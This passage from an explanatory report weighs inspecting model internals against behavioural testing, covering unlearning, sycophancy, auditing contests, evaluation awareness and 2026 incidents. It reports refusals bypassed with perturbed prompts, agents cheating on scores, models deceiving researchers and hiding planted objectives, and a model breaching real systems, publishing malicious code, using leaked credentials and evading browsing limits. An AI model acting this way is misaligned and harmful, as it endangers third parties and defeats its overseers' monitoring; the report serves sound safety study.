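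### Why a refusal doesn't show that the text is gone

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 at first refused to continue the book. Ahmed and colleagues got past these refusals by sending the same request many times with random changes, such as odd capital letters, shuffled words and digits in place of letters. The prompts contained only the opening of the novel, so the rest of what Claude wrote must have come from its parameters. Tuning had trained the model not to recite the text but had not removed it.

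GPT-4.1's 4 percent is therefore hard to interpret, because the model reproduced part of the first chapter and then refused to continue. The figure measures how well its refusals held up, and the model may have memorised much more. A company that tests its assistant with a few hundred direct requests for personal data has the same problem, because it would probably see only refusals even if an altered prompt could get past them.

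### Unlearning that hides knowledge

Under EU law, people can in many cases require a company to erase their personal data. Training a new model without the data takes too long to do for every request, so unlearning methods alter the existing model so that it behaves as if it had never read certain text. The simplest method, gradient ascent, adjusts the parameters to raise the loss on the unwanted text, which is the reverse of ordinary training.

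The loss depends only on the model's output probabilities. Blocking an answer just before the output raises the loss as effectively as erasing the answer from the model, so this kind of training does not particularly favor erasure.

In the second part of their November 2026 work, Shone and Dunlap examined open models that researchers had trained to forget cybersecurity knowledge useful to attackers. They concluded that most of the unlearning methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. The usual test has 1,987 multiple-choice questions, and some of the models scored close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. Shone and Dunlap removed the letters A to D and compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of the answers. 凤凰网 reports that 14 of the 23 models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

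Examining the neurons helped show how the methods hid the answers. In the models that did best on the usual test, cybersecurity text seemed to act like a backdoor trigger and disrupt the computation that followed. With gradient ascent and three other methods, the model seemed to reach the answer about halfway through its layers and then suppress it near the output. For two more methods, removing a single direction from the activations raised the share of questions where the model ranked the right answer first from 32–47 percent to 72–84 percent. In several models, restoring a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state brought back some of the answers.

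The other nine models may have lost the knowledge, or they may still contain it in a form that is harder to extract. Hacking skills are also harder to isolate than a phone number, because a model can work out some answers from general knowledge of computers.

In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on biographies of 200 invented authors, then used four unlearning methods to make it forget two of them. Several methods worked well by the standard measure, because the model answered direct questions much like one that had never read the two biographies. The researchers then had another model disguise the questions as role-play, sentences to complete and other forms, and revise the attempts that failed. These attacks succeeded 72.8 to 84.3 percent of the time, compared with 87.5 percent before unlearning.

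The exact leak rates may be unreliable. A judge model scored how much each answer revealed, and any score above 0.2 counted as a leak. When people checked ten answers, they agreed with the judge on seven. Some attacks also offered a choice of answers, so a model that had never read the biographies would have guessed a few correctly. But the large gap between the standard measure and the attacks is good evidence that direct questions are a poor test of forgetting.

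Better methods may exist. *BLADE* (2026) reports that, on the same set of invented authors, two methods reduced the probability of the forgotten answers to 1 percent or less without making the model much less useful. They also did well when the researchers reworded the questions. But the researchers ran only small tests of whether further training would bring the answers back, which is where unlearning has been weakest. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes that a few steps of further training defeat current unlearning methods. Anyone who has downloaded a model can train it this way, but most customers of a closed model can't.

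Removing a fact from a model can also cause it to give a wrong answer. Shone and Dunlap had to switch off between 44 and 273 neurons to delete most of the facts they tried. When they interfered with the neurons that helped a model recall who wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, it named Borges instead of García Márquez. If a person asked a company to delete their date of birth, the assistant might then give a wrong one.

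### Whether a model contains copies

Courts have begun to decide whether a model contains the works it memorised, and they disagree. In November 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters. ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics of well-known German songs in response to simple prompts. The court held that the lyrics in the model's parameters and in its answers were both copies that could infringe copyright. OpenAI appealed.

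A week earlier, the High Court in London had reached the opposite conclusion about Stability AI's image generator, Stable Diffusion. Getty Images argued that the model was an infringing copy of its photographs and that Stability had brought it into the UK. The judge rejected this because the model's parameters didn't store the photographs. Getty had already dropped its claim about the training because it lacked evidence that any of it took place in the UK. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* reports that Getty has appealed and that the Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in November 2026.

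The Munich court repeated its view in July 2026, when it ruled for GEMA against Suno, which makes an AI music generator. Rath (2026) reports in *Klage der Gema* that Suno must pay damages. According to The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026), the court compared the model to JPEG and MP3 files, which lose some detail but still contain a copy.

The comparison fits a song that a model recites on request, because the model must have stored nearly all of the words, but not most training data, which nobody can extract and which a model has no room to store. The English judge's description is therefore accurate for most works, and the Munich court's is accurate for a few. The evidence supports deciding the question for each work rather than for a whole model.

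American judges have left room for this in two rulings that treated training as fair use within limits, noting that the authors hadn't shown the models could reproduce substantial parts of their books. After Ahmed and colleagues' results, other authors may be able to show this. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that an adviser to the EU's top court has also suggested Google could be liable when Gemini's answers infringe copyright. Liability for answers wouldn't depend on what the model's parameters contain.

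### Testing whether a text is still there

If a model produces a long, unpredictable text from a prompt that doesn't contain it, the model holds the text. A failed attempt proves little, since a different prompt might work. It is more informative to compare the model with a reference model that never saw the text. Morris and colleagues measure what a model has memorised about a text x as

memorised bits = log₂(P_model(x) / P_reference(x)), or zero if this is negative

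Suppose the text is a ten-digit phone number. A reference model that can only guess gives the number a probability of one in 10 billion, or about 33 bits. If the model under test gives the number a probability of one in 1,000, that model holds about 23 of those bits, although someone who asked for the number 20 times would probably never see it.

This measure also depends on the output, so an unlearning method that blocks the answer near the end could make it misleading. In 2024, Deeb and Roger avoided this problem by tuning unlearned models on some of the supposedly forgotten facts, then testing them on others that nobody could infer from the first group. Accuracy on the second group returned to 88 percent of its level before unlearning, which shouldn't have happened if the models had really lost those facts.

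A convincing test would combine these methods on a model whose training data is public, such as Olmo 3. Researchers could train one model on that data plus a thousand invented phone numbers, train a second on the data alone, and apply an unlearning method to the first. Attackers could then try to recover the numbers by using any prompts, tuning both models on half of the numbers, and altering individual neurons. If they recovered no more of the remaining numbers from the first model than from the second, the method would have deleted the numbers as far as anyone could tell. Only the companies that made the most widely used assistants could run this test on them, because nobody else has the data to train the second model.

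## Models that flatter and agree with their users

An assistant can also fail without being attacked, by telling users what they want to hear. This tendency, called sycophancy, includes flattering users, agreeing with false claims and encouraging bad ideas. In tests from 2023, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 percent of questions when the user asked whether it was sure.

Sycophancy is a good case for judging how much opacity matters, because ordinary tests can measure it and OpenAI has described in detail how it released a sycophantic model.

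### How approval becomes flattery

An assistant can learn to flatter its users without anyone programming it to. If the people who compare answers for preference training slightly favor answers that agree with the user over equally good ones that disagree, the assistant learns to agree.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for this bias in 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's preference data. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted a formula to people's choices:

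P(A preferred to B) = σ(Σ αᵢφᵢ)

Here φᵢ is 1 if answer A has more of feature i, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they are equal. The weight αᵢ measures how much feature i matters, and σ converts the total into a probability. The formula predicted 71.3 percent of choices on new pairs, about as well as a 52-billion-parameter reward model. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen. No single feature changed the probability by more than about 6 percentage points.

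A bias of that size can still have a large effect, because training optimises the reward. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, give the reward that direct preference optimisation implies for an answer y:

r(y) = β ln(π(y) / π₀(y))

The model gives the answer probability π₀ before training and π afterwards, and β controls how far training can shift that probability. Suppose a flattering answer beats an otherwise equal honest one 56 percent of the time. The difference in reward is then ln(0.56/0.44), or 0.24. If β is 0.1 and training runs to completion, the odds of the flattering answer rise by a factor of e^2.4, about 11. If the two answers started out equally likely, the flattering one would end up at 92 percent and the honest one at 8 percent.

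Real training rewards many things at once, so the outcome is less predictable. Sharma and colleagues found that optimising against Claude 2's reward model increased some kinds of sycophancy and reduced others. When users stated a misconception, the reward model scored a persuasive answer that agreed with them above a bare correction 95 percent of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the error above the agreeable answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeable answer still scored higher 45 percent of the time.

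### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately, including better use of memory and fresher data. It also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

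The update did well in OpenAI's offline tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and did not name sycophancy. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and were researching related problems such as emotional reliance. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mainly with malicious users. OpenAI weighed the good results against a few testers' unease and released the update.

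OpenAI had finished releasing the new model by Friday 25 April. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's hidden instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. It promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and to let them choose between several default personalities. In its second, on 2 May, it described the release as "the wrong call" and promised to test for sycophancy before each release and let behaviour problems block a launch even when user trials looked good. It would also give hands-on testing more weight, invite some users to try models early,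 and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

### Whether opacity was to blame

The update reached the public mainly because OpenAI had no ordinary test for sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues had published their tests and code in 2023, and anyone can run such tests without looking inside a model. The user trial was also weaker evidence than it seemed, because users' approval had helped to train the model. A model that had learned to win approval could be expected to do well in a trial that measured it.

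The published tests might still have missed part of the problem. They measured whether a model gave in on factual questions, repeated users' mistakes or praised work because the user liked it, but not whether it encouraged someone to act on impulse.

Opacity made the failure harder to foresee and explain. Nobody could predict from the individual changes how they would act together. Even after the rollback, OpenAI could say only that each change "may have played a part". A good sycophancy test would probably have stopped the release, but the company still would not have known in advance which combination to avoid.

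### Which stage of training is responsible

Preference training may not be the main cause of sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy tests on three open models after each stage of training. In all nine comparisons, the model's score after supervised fine-tuning was already at least 92 percent of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

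Blank and colleagues found a much larger effect in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. They asked it multiple-choice questions that it could answer correctly, then told it that it was wrong. It switched to a wrong answer 12 percent of the time before preference training and 32 percent afterwards.

Yang and colleagues also tested a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, but they used a series of increasingly forceful objections. The model's sycophancy score was already 60.5 percent before preference training and rose only to 63.8 percent afterward. The different tests probably explain much of the disagreement, since a model that already gives way to strong pressure has less room to get worse. For another open model, Tülu 3, both groups found that preference training slightly reduced this kind of sycophancy. The effect of preference training therefore seems to depend heavily on the data.

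Someone reading Olmo 3's training data would almost certainly miss the source of its sycophancy. Only 11 of about 260,000 examples contained a user correcting a fact, and the assistant didn't wrongly back down in any of them. The sycophancy came from the preference pairs. For about half of them, Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred answer and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. This was an easy way to get a better and a worse answer, but the larger model was also 22.5 times as sycophantic on the researchers' test. Training on these pairs alone produced a model that gave way 35 percent of the time. When the researchers swapped the labels, so that the smaller model's answers became the preferred ones, the figure was 0.6 percent.

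Human raters also favour agreement less consistently than the usual explanation implies. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three collections of human preferences and distinguished agreement with valid claims from unwarranted agreement. Overall, raters preferred the more agreeable answer only slightly more often than the less agreeable one, and this preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate. When users made invalid moral or personal claims, voters on the public site Chatbot Arena favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 percentage points, while raters in Community Alignment, a project designed to capture diverse values, favoured the less agreeable one by 2.3 points.

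AI judges can introduce the same bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness. The instructions for "social harmony" rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained a small Llama model on instructions for 20 such values. It agreed inappropriately 39.9 percent of the time, compared with 36.9 percent when the instructions favoured the opposite values. The researchers had chosen values likely to produce this effect, so the result doesn't show how common it is. A developer could have spotted the problem by reading the instructions.

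### Recent models and their effects on users

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also gave 14 models 3,298 messages designed to provoke inappropriate agreement. Their rates of such agreement ranged from 0.18 to 47.88 percent, so developers can nearly eliminate this behaviour on at least one demanding test. When the researchers put a one-paragraph profile of the user before the message, the rate rose in every model, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. A profile of someone else made little difference. These results support OpenAI's suspicion that memory can make sycophancy worse.

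Models agreed inappropriately 34.2 percent of the time with users who seemed unwilling to hear disagreement, and 14.0 percent of the time with users who seemed open to it. The people who most need correction may be the least likely to get it. These rates come from messages written to cause trouble rather than from everyday conversations, and the test included no model newer than Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

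Sycophancy can distort people's judgement because they treat agreement as evidence. Suppose a user is 60 percent sure of a claim and believes the assistant is right 80 percent of the time. If the assistant agrees, the user should become about 86 percent sure. But if the assistant would have agreed whatever the user said, its agreement is not evidence, and the user should stay at 60 percent.

Yang and colleagues cite experiments in which sycophantic models made people's attitudes more extreme, increased their overconfidence and misled beginners solving problems. A 2026 study in *Science* found that such models made people less inclined to act for others' benefit and more dependent on the AI. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes research in which participants trusted sycophantic models more and rated them as less biased. A company that relies on users' ratings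 can therefore mistake a harmful increase in sycophancy for an improvement.

### Finding a direction for sycophancy

Inspecting a model's activations offers another way to detect and reduce sycophancy. A persona vector is a direction in those activations that corresponds to a trait. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) describes how to extract one. Researchers prompt the model to answer some questions sycophantically and similar questions without sycophancy. A judge model discards answers that are incoherent or don't show the intended behaviour. Like the assistant axis, the vector is the difference between two average activations, here for the remaining sycophantic and non-sycophantic answers.

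Adding the persona vector for sycophancy makes the model more sycophantic, and subtracting it makes the model less so. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that usable persona vectors began to form within the first 0.22 percent of Olmo 3's pretraining, and that vectors from early in pretraining could still steer the finished assistant. This fits the finding that sycophancy begins before preference training, though a model can represent a trait without showing it.

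Researchers can use the same vector to flag training data by running each example through the model and measuring how far the activations point along the vector. *Concept Influence* (2026) reports that removing examples selected by vector-based methods reduced sycophancy more than removing those selected by influence functions. Yang and colleagues scored whole datasets this way and found that the four highest-scoring datasets for every model came from supervised fine-tuning, although they warn that a high score doesn't prove a dataset caused the trait.

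Filtering works much less well when no individual example looks sycophantic. Blank and colleagues used a related method, based on a probe, to remove up to 60,000 examples from Olmo 3's preference data, but this had little effect on sycophancy. The signal was spread thinly across the whole dataset. An ordinary test of the trained model easily detected the sycophancy.

Steering a finished model is more effective. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) subtracted the sycophancy vector from three open models during generation. The models' sycophancy scores fell below 6 percent, and their answers remained coherent.

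Tang and colleagues also tried adding the vector during training on sycophantic examples and removing it afterwards, so that the vector would supply the sycophancy and the weights wouldn't have to learn it. Training without the vector pushed sycophancy to at least 89 percent in all three models, while the strongest steering reduced it only to between 28 and 76 percent. The method also raised the largest model's compliance with unsafe requests on one test from 42 to 59 percent, although the model's general knowledge and coherence hardly changed. A developer who used this method would still need a broad set of behavioural tests.

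Successful steering doesn't prove that researchers have found the cause of sycophancy. In *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), vectors for general roles such as a sceptic or a judge achieved 68 percent of a targeted vector's reduction in sycophancy in one model and 98 percent in another, though they pointed in quite different directions from the targeted vector. Pushing a model towards a critical role can evidently offset sycophancy without correcting its cause.

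### One trait or several

A single sycophancy score or vector may combine different behaviours. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, separated agreement with a false claim, agreement with a true claim, and exaggerated praise. If a user says that 18 − 12 is 5, an assistant that can calculate the correct answer, 6, can correct the user and still call them brilliant, or it can accept the wrong answer without praise.

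The researchers made a vector for each behaviour in Qwen3-30B. The vectors for true and false agreement were almost identical in early layers, with a cosine similarity of 0.99. The similarity fell to 0.07 by layer 25, then rose somewhat in the last layers. The vector for praise stayed nearly perpendicular to both. Steering along the vector for false agreement changed that behaviour by 16.6 percentage points on average, while the larger of the changes in the other two behaviours averaged 1 point. The model therefore represents agreeing with a user who is right differently from agreeing with one who is wrong, although both answers may use the same words.

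Other work supports this. Templeton and colleagues found a separate feature for sycophantic praise in Claude 3 Sonnet. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) reports that collections of sycophantic answers fall into two groups, and that a probe trained on one group does poorly on the other. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), no learned feature had a cosine similarity above 0.38 with the sycophancy vector.

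There is fairly strong evidence that sycophantic agreement and sycophantic praise are separate traits. Vennemeyer and colleagues also tested agreement in realistic conversations, but their evidence on praise comes mainly from artificial examples. They didn't study emotional validation, which was a large part of the problem with GPT-4o. Their result is still useful for designing ordinary tests, because a model that stops accepting false claims may continue to flatter people.

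### AI agents that reduce sycophancy

In August 2026, Anthropic researchers Chen, Wen and Kirchner showed in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* how much developers can achieve with good tests and little knowledge of a model's internals. They asked teams of AI agents to reduce ten problems, including sycophancy, deception and hallucination, in small open models. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. The agents proposed training methods, tried each one for about 30 minutes on a single graphics processor, and shared the results.

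For each benchmark, the researchers measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

gap closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A model that improves from 60 to 70 percent closes a quarter of the gap to 100 percent. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of this share across three to five benchmarks, so a method scored zero if any benchmark did not improve. For sycophancy, 98 percent of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers.

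The best methods improved all ten behaviours on benchmarks the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to larger models. But in two standard runs on sycophancy, the agents closed only 23 and 29 percent of the gap.

The agents' methods also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced researchers on all seven problems for which people submitted ideas. The comparison favours the agents, since the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts. The agents were also caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a luckier score.

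In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Using about 2,400 training examples, it raised the model's score to 65 percent in simulated conversations covering all ten problems. The released version, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 percent.

These results support better tests as the first remedy for known kinds of sycophancy. This remedy helps less with a problem that nobody has thought to measure, because agents then have no score to improve. Even for a known problem, optimising for only one benchmark produced no improvement that generalised.

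### How to compare inspection with better tests

None of these experiments with persona vectors examined whether inspecting a model's activations would reveal sycophancy that a good set of tests had missed. Researchers could find out by recreating OpenAI's situation with an open model, training a dozen versions on different combinations of reward signals, some of which included users' approval. Two teams of auditors would receive tests for false agreement, praise and emotional validation, but only one team could also read the models' activations. Both would then predict how each version would behave in long conversations with volunteers, including kinds of sycophancy that the tests didn't cover. Unless the team with the activations predicted better without raising more false alarms, developers should spend their money on more varied tests instead of inspection.

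In a harder version, the teams would make their predictions before training, using the data, the reward signals and the original model's activations. OpenAI needed to make this kind of prediction in April 2025, when changes that looked harmless individually combined to make its model sycophantic.

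## Whether inspection finds faults that testing misses

Experiments could settle much of the disagreement over whether developers need to inspect a model's internals or can rely on tests. If reading a model's activations regularly turned up faults that good tests miss, skipping this step would be an avoidable risk; otherwise, developers could do without it. One such experiment is an auditing contest, in which researchers secretly train a fault into a model and give other people or AI agents different kinds of access to see who can find it.

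### From human teams to AI agents

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known contest with human auditors, which Marks and colleagues ran in 2025. The model's hidden objective was a form of reward hacking, in which it pursued a high score from its grader instead of doing the task well. Marks and colleagues also trained it to conceal this objective, because a model that reveals its objective when asked is too easy to audit. Three of the four teams found the objective.

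That result shows auditors can uncover a concealed objective, but testing one model isn't enough to establish which tools work in general. In another 2025 contest, Taylor and colleagues used models that deliberately did badly on tests of ability, and auditors who could only query the models failed to identify them. Contests with human auditors are also hard to repeat, because the auditors can't search again for a fault they already know. A team at Anthropic therefore replaced the people with AI agents, which can start afresh each time.

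Sheshadri and colleagues extended this approach to 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 faults. Some faults, such as flattering every user, are easy to notice. Others, such as giving nothing but positive feedback to people from Anthropic, appear only in certain situations.

The researchers trained each fault into models in two ways. They trained one set of models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the fault, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and another set on 40,000 documents describing a model that had it. They then trained every model not to disclose its fault, using one of two methods. The weaker method used example answers that did not reveal the fault, and the stronger one also penalised answers that did. This produced four versions of each fault.

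The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model and usually had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and a judge model counted the audit as a success if any of them was right. The agent audited each model 16 times with each tool, so each tool's overall success rate comes from 896 audits.

### Better prompts beat internal tools

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of audits. The best tool raised this to 58.0 percent without reading any activations. It removed the chat markers and had the model continue raw text, which can bring out information that the model leaves out of its replies as an assistant. Two other prompting tools reached 53.2 and 51.6 percent. One had the model write the user's next message, and the other set the first words of the model's answer.

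In all three cases, a helper model wrote a varied set of prompts. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, it did no better than with chat alone. The agent never used text completion in two-thirds of the audits that offered it without a helper.

Five other tools used the model's internals: a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle, a method that translates a middle layer's activations into words, and two kinds of steering. Their average effect, compared with chat alone, depended on how the model had learned its fault and learned to hide it.

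| How the model learned the fault | How it learned to hide it | Change in success rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker method | +6.7 |
| Demonstrations | Weaker method | about +1 |
| Documents | Stronger method | −3.5 |
| Demonstrations | Stronger method | −3.8 |

The four groups were the same size, so the average gain from internal tools was close to zero. Steering models towards honesty was especially harmful, cutting the success rate to 22.3 percent. The steered models often produced confessions to faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads.

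Internal tools did help in some cases. In one version of a model whose fault was scepticism towards laws regulating AI, the agent found the fault in only one of 16 audits with chat alone. It succeeded in eight with a sparse autoencoder, because features for regulation and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy, and in 14 with an activation oracle. But two of the prompting tools raised the number to 15.

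None of the internal tools helped with the model that favoured people from Anthropic. Making the model write users' messages revealed the fault in 15 of 16 audits of one version and 14 of 16 of another, because the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. In both examples, an auditor with better prompts would not have needed to inspect the model's internals.

This seems to conflict with Shone and Dunlap's results, in which steering and neuron readings nearly doubled an auditor's success. Their auditor had information about what tuning had changed, whereas AuditBench applied its internal tools to the tuned model alone. A developer always has the earlier version, so Shone and Dunlap's setting is closer to a developer's own audit. But AuditBench suggests that Shone and Dunlap's outputs-only auditor might have done much better with good prompting tools.

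The auditors also differed. Shone and Dunlap used Claude Opus 5.5, a much more capable model than Haiku 4.5. Sheshadri and colleagues found that their agent often had the right evidence but failed to use it. One model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The autoencoder showed features for the format of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding. A stronger auditor might have followed up on those features, though it would probably also write better prompts.

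The scoring was also generous, since an agent could make nine wrong guesses without penalty. Every model had a planted fault, so the success rates don't show how often an auditor would wrongly report a fault in a sound model.

### When a model recognises the test

Testing has a weakness that better prompts may not fix. A model may behave well because it recognises that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. In the simplest case, a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and then

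measured rate = (1 − a) × r

Here a is the share of tests the model recognises, and r is how often it misbehaves in the same situations when it doesn't recognise them as tests. If r is 10 percent and the model recognises nine tests in ten, the developer measures a misbehaviour rate of 1 percent. Passing every test also becomes weaker evidence that r is low. By the 3/n rule, 3,000 tests without a failure normally rule out failure rates above 0.1 percent. If the model recognised 2,700 of them, only the other 300 provide evidence about r, and the limit rises to 1 percent.

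A developer who knew how often a model recognizes that it is being tested could correct for it. The easiest way to estimate this is to count how often the model mentions a test in its written reasoning. But Anthropic cites evaluations in the system card for Claude Mythos 5, the report published with the model, as evidence that models don't always write down what they are thinking, so the count is likely to be too low.

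Activations can give a second estimate of whether a model recognises that it is being tested, as descriptions of them did for one coding benchmark. Steering experiments have also shown that Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested lowered its measured misbehaviour. Detecting this awareness is the strongest case for inspection, because behavioural tests have trouble measuring it. The alternative is to compare the model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real use, when people are already relying on it.

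Nobody knows how accurate these estimates are. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had already warned that evaluation awareness might have weakened the alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, and noted misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. In case studies of agents that altered records or hid changes to code, Anthropic found signs of awareness in some runs and cautioned that the lack of signs in other runs doesn't rule out subtler forms.

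### How the faults of 2026 came to light

Ordinary tests had a clear success in September, when OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company confirmed the decision on 28 September. According to *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026), OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one on staying within the authorised scope of a task and the other on reporting what it had done. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), citing a Wall Street Journal report, adds that the model had tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers.

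OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October, so the tests caught the problem in time. By contrast, OpenAI had no test for sycophancy when it released the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. OpenAI's safety overview for the earlier GPT-6 Astra also describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model before staff use it, and monitoring of everything the company's agents do, including their written reasoning.

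Four Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises that required them to retrieve a secret from a target machine. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic's pre-release auditing had given no warning of misalignment this severe.

Anthropic found these cases in logs. It found three by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed some transcripts that also involved internet access, and in August Anthropic found a fourth case among them, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no further cases of similar severity.

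In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described the environment as a simulation, and in July Anthropic took this to be what it believed. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists a critic's complaint that the company had also told Congress, in a letter it later walked back, that the misconfiguration best explained the incidents.

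Anthropic changed its mind mainly because of behavioural experiments. Its researchers restarted the model at different points in the transcript and altered the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model mentioned possible harm more often but behaved much the same. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies that saw the results of the original model's actions one at a time, without the earlier context, were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue.

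Inspection contributed little to this diagnosis. The analysis of activations only "weakly" suggested that some of the model's statements were inconsistent with its internal state or expressed more confidence than that state indicated. Reading the model's written reasoning misled a new monitor that Anthropic tried. The monitor, which reads reasoning after the event, missed the Mythos 5 case because the reasoning led it to conclude that nothing was real. Monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen caught the case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes one that stops an attempt to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person.

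The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found similar behaviour while testing Mythos 5's hacking skills. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took actions outside the exercise in nine of 43 runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. The test exposed the fault, but it was designed to measure ability, and the model's actions affected real people.

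When Anthropic recreated the PyPI situation in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly this time, that the environment was simulated. In this situation, a model that recognises a test might behave worse because it thinks nobody will get hurt.

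XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the newer models behave better because of training or because they detect that they are being tested. Inspection could help decide between these explanations if it reliably showed what the models treated as real, but so far it hasn't settled the question.

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less serious cases on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. Claude had run commands on a server through a software flaw, submitted a sensitive form, reached data that required a token or a fee, and used link shorteners to get around limits on its browsing tool. Anthropic considered the impact minimal. The company cut live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal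 Tests* (Southern, 2026).

Anthropic observed all these actions during evaluations and internal use, and an ordinary log of a model's actions would record each of them. Catching such actions requires monitoring what Claude does, but not reading its activations.

### What METR's agreement rests on

Anthropic argued in its August report that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the report, notes that the previous rating was "very low". Anthropic's argument includes the claims that models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed.

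Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but more because the models' capabilities were limited than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the Risk Report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

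Anthropic could have vetoed publication of METR's review but made no redactions. METR relied on Anthropic's internal report and didn't test or inspect the models for the review, so the review gives little support to either side of the dispute over inspection. It does suggest that neither Anthropic's tests nor its internal analyses are good enough yet to replace limited capability as the main reason for confidence. Limited capability will become a weaker reason as models improve.

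### Whether planted faults resemble natural ones

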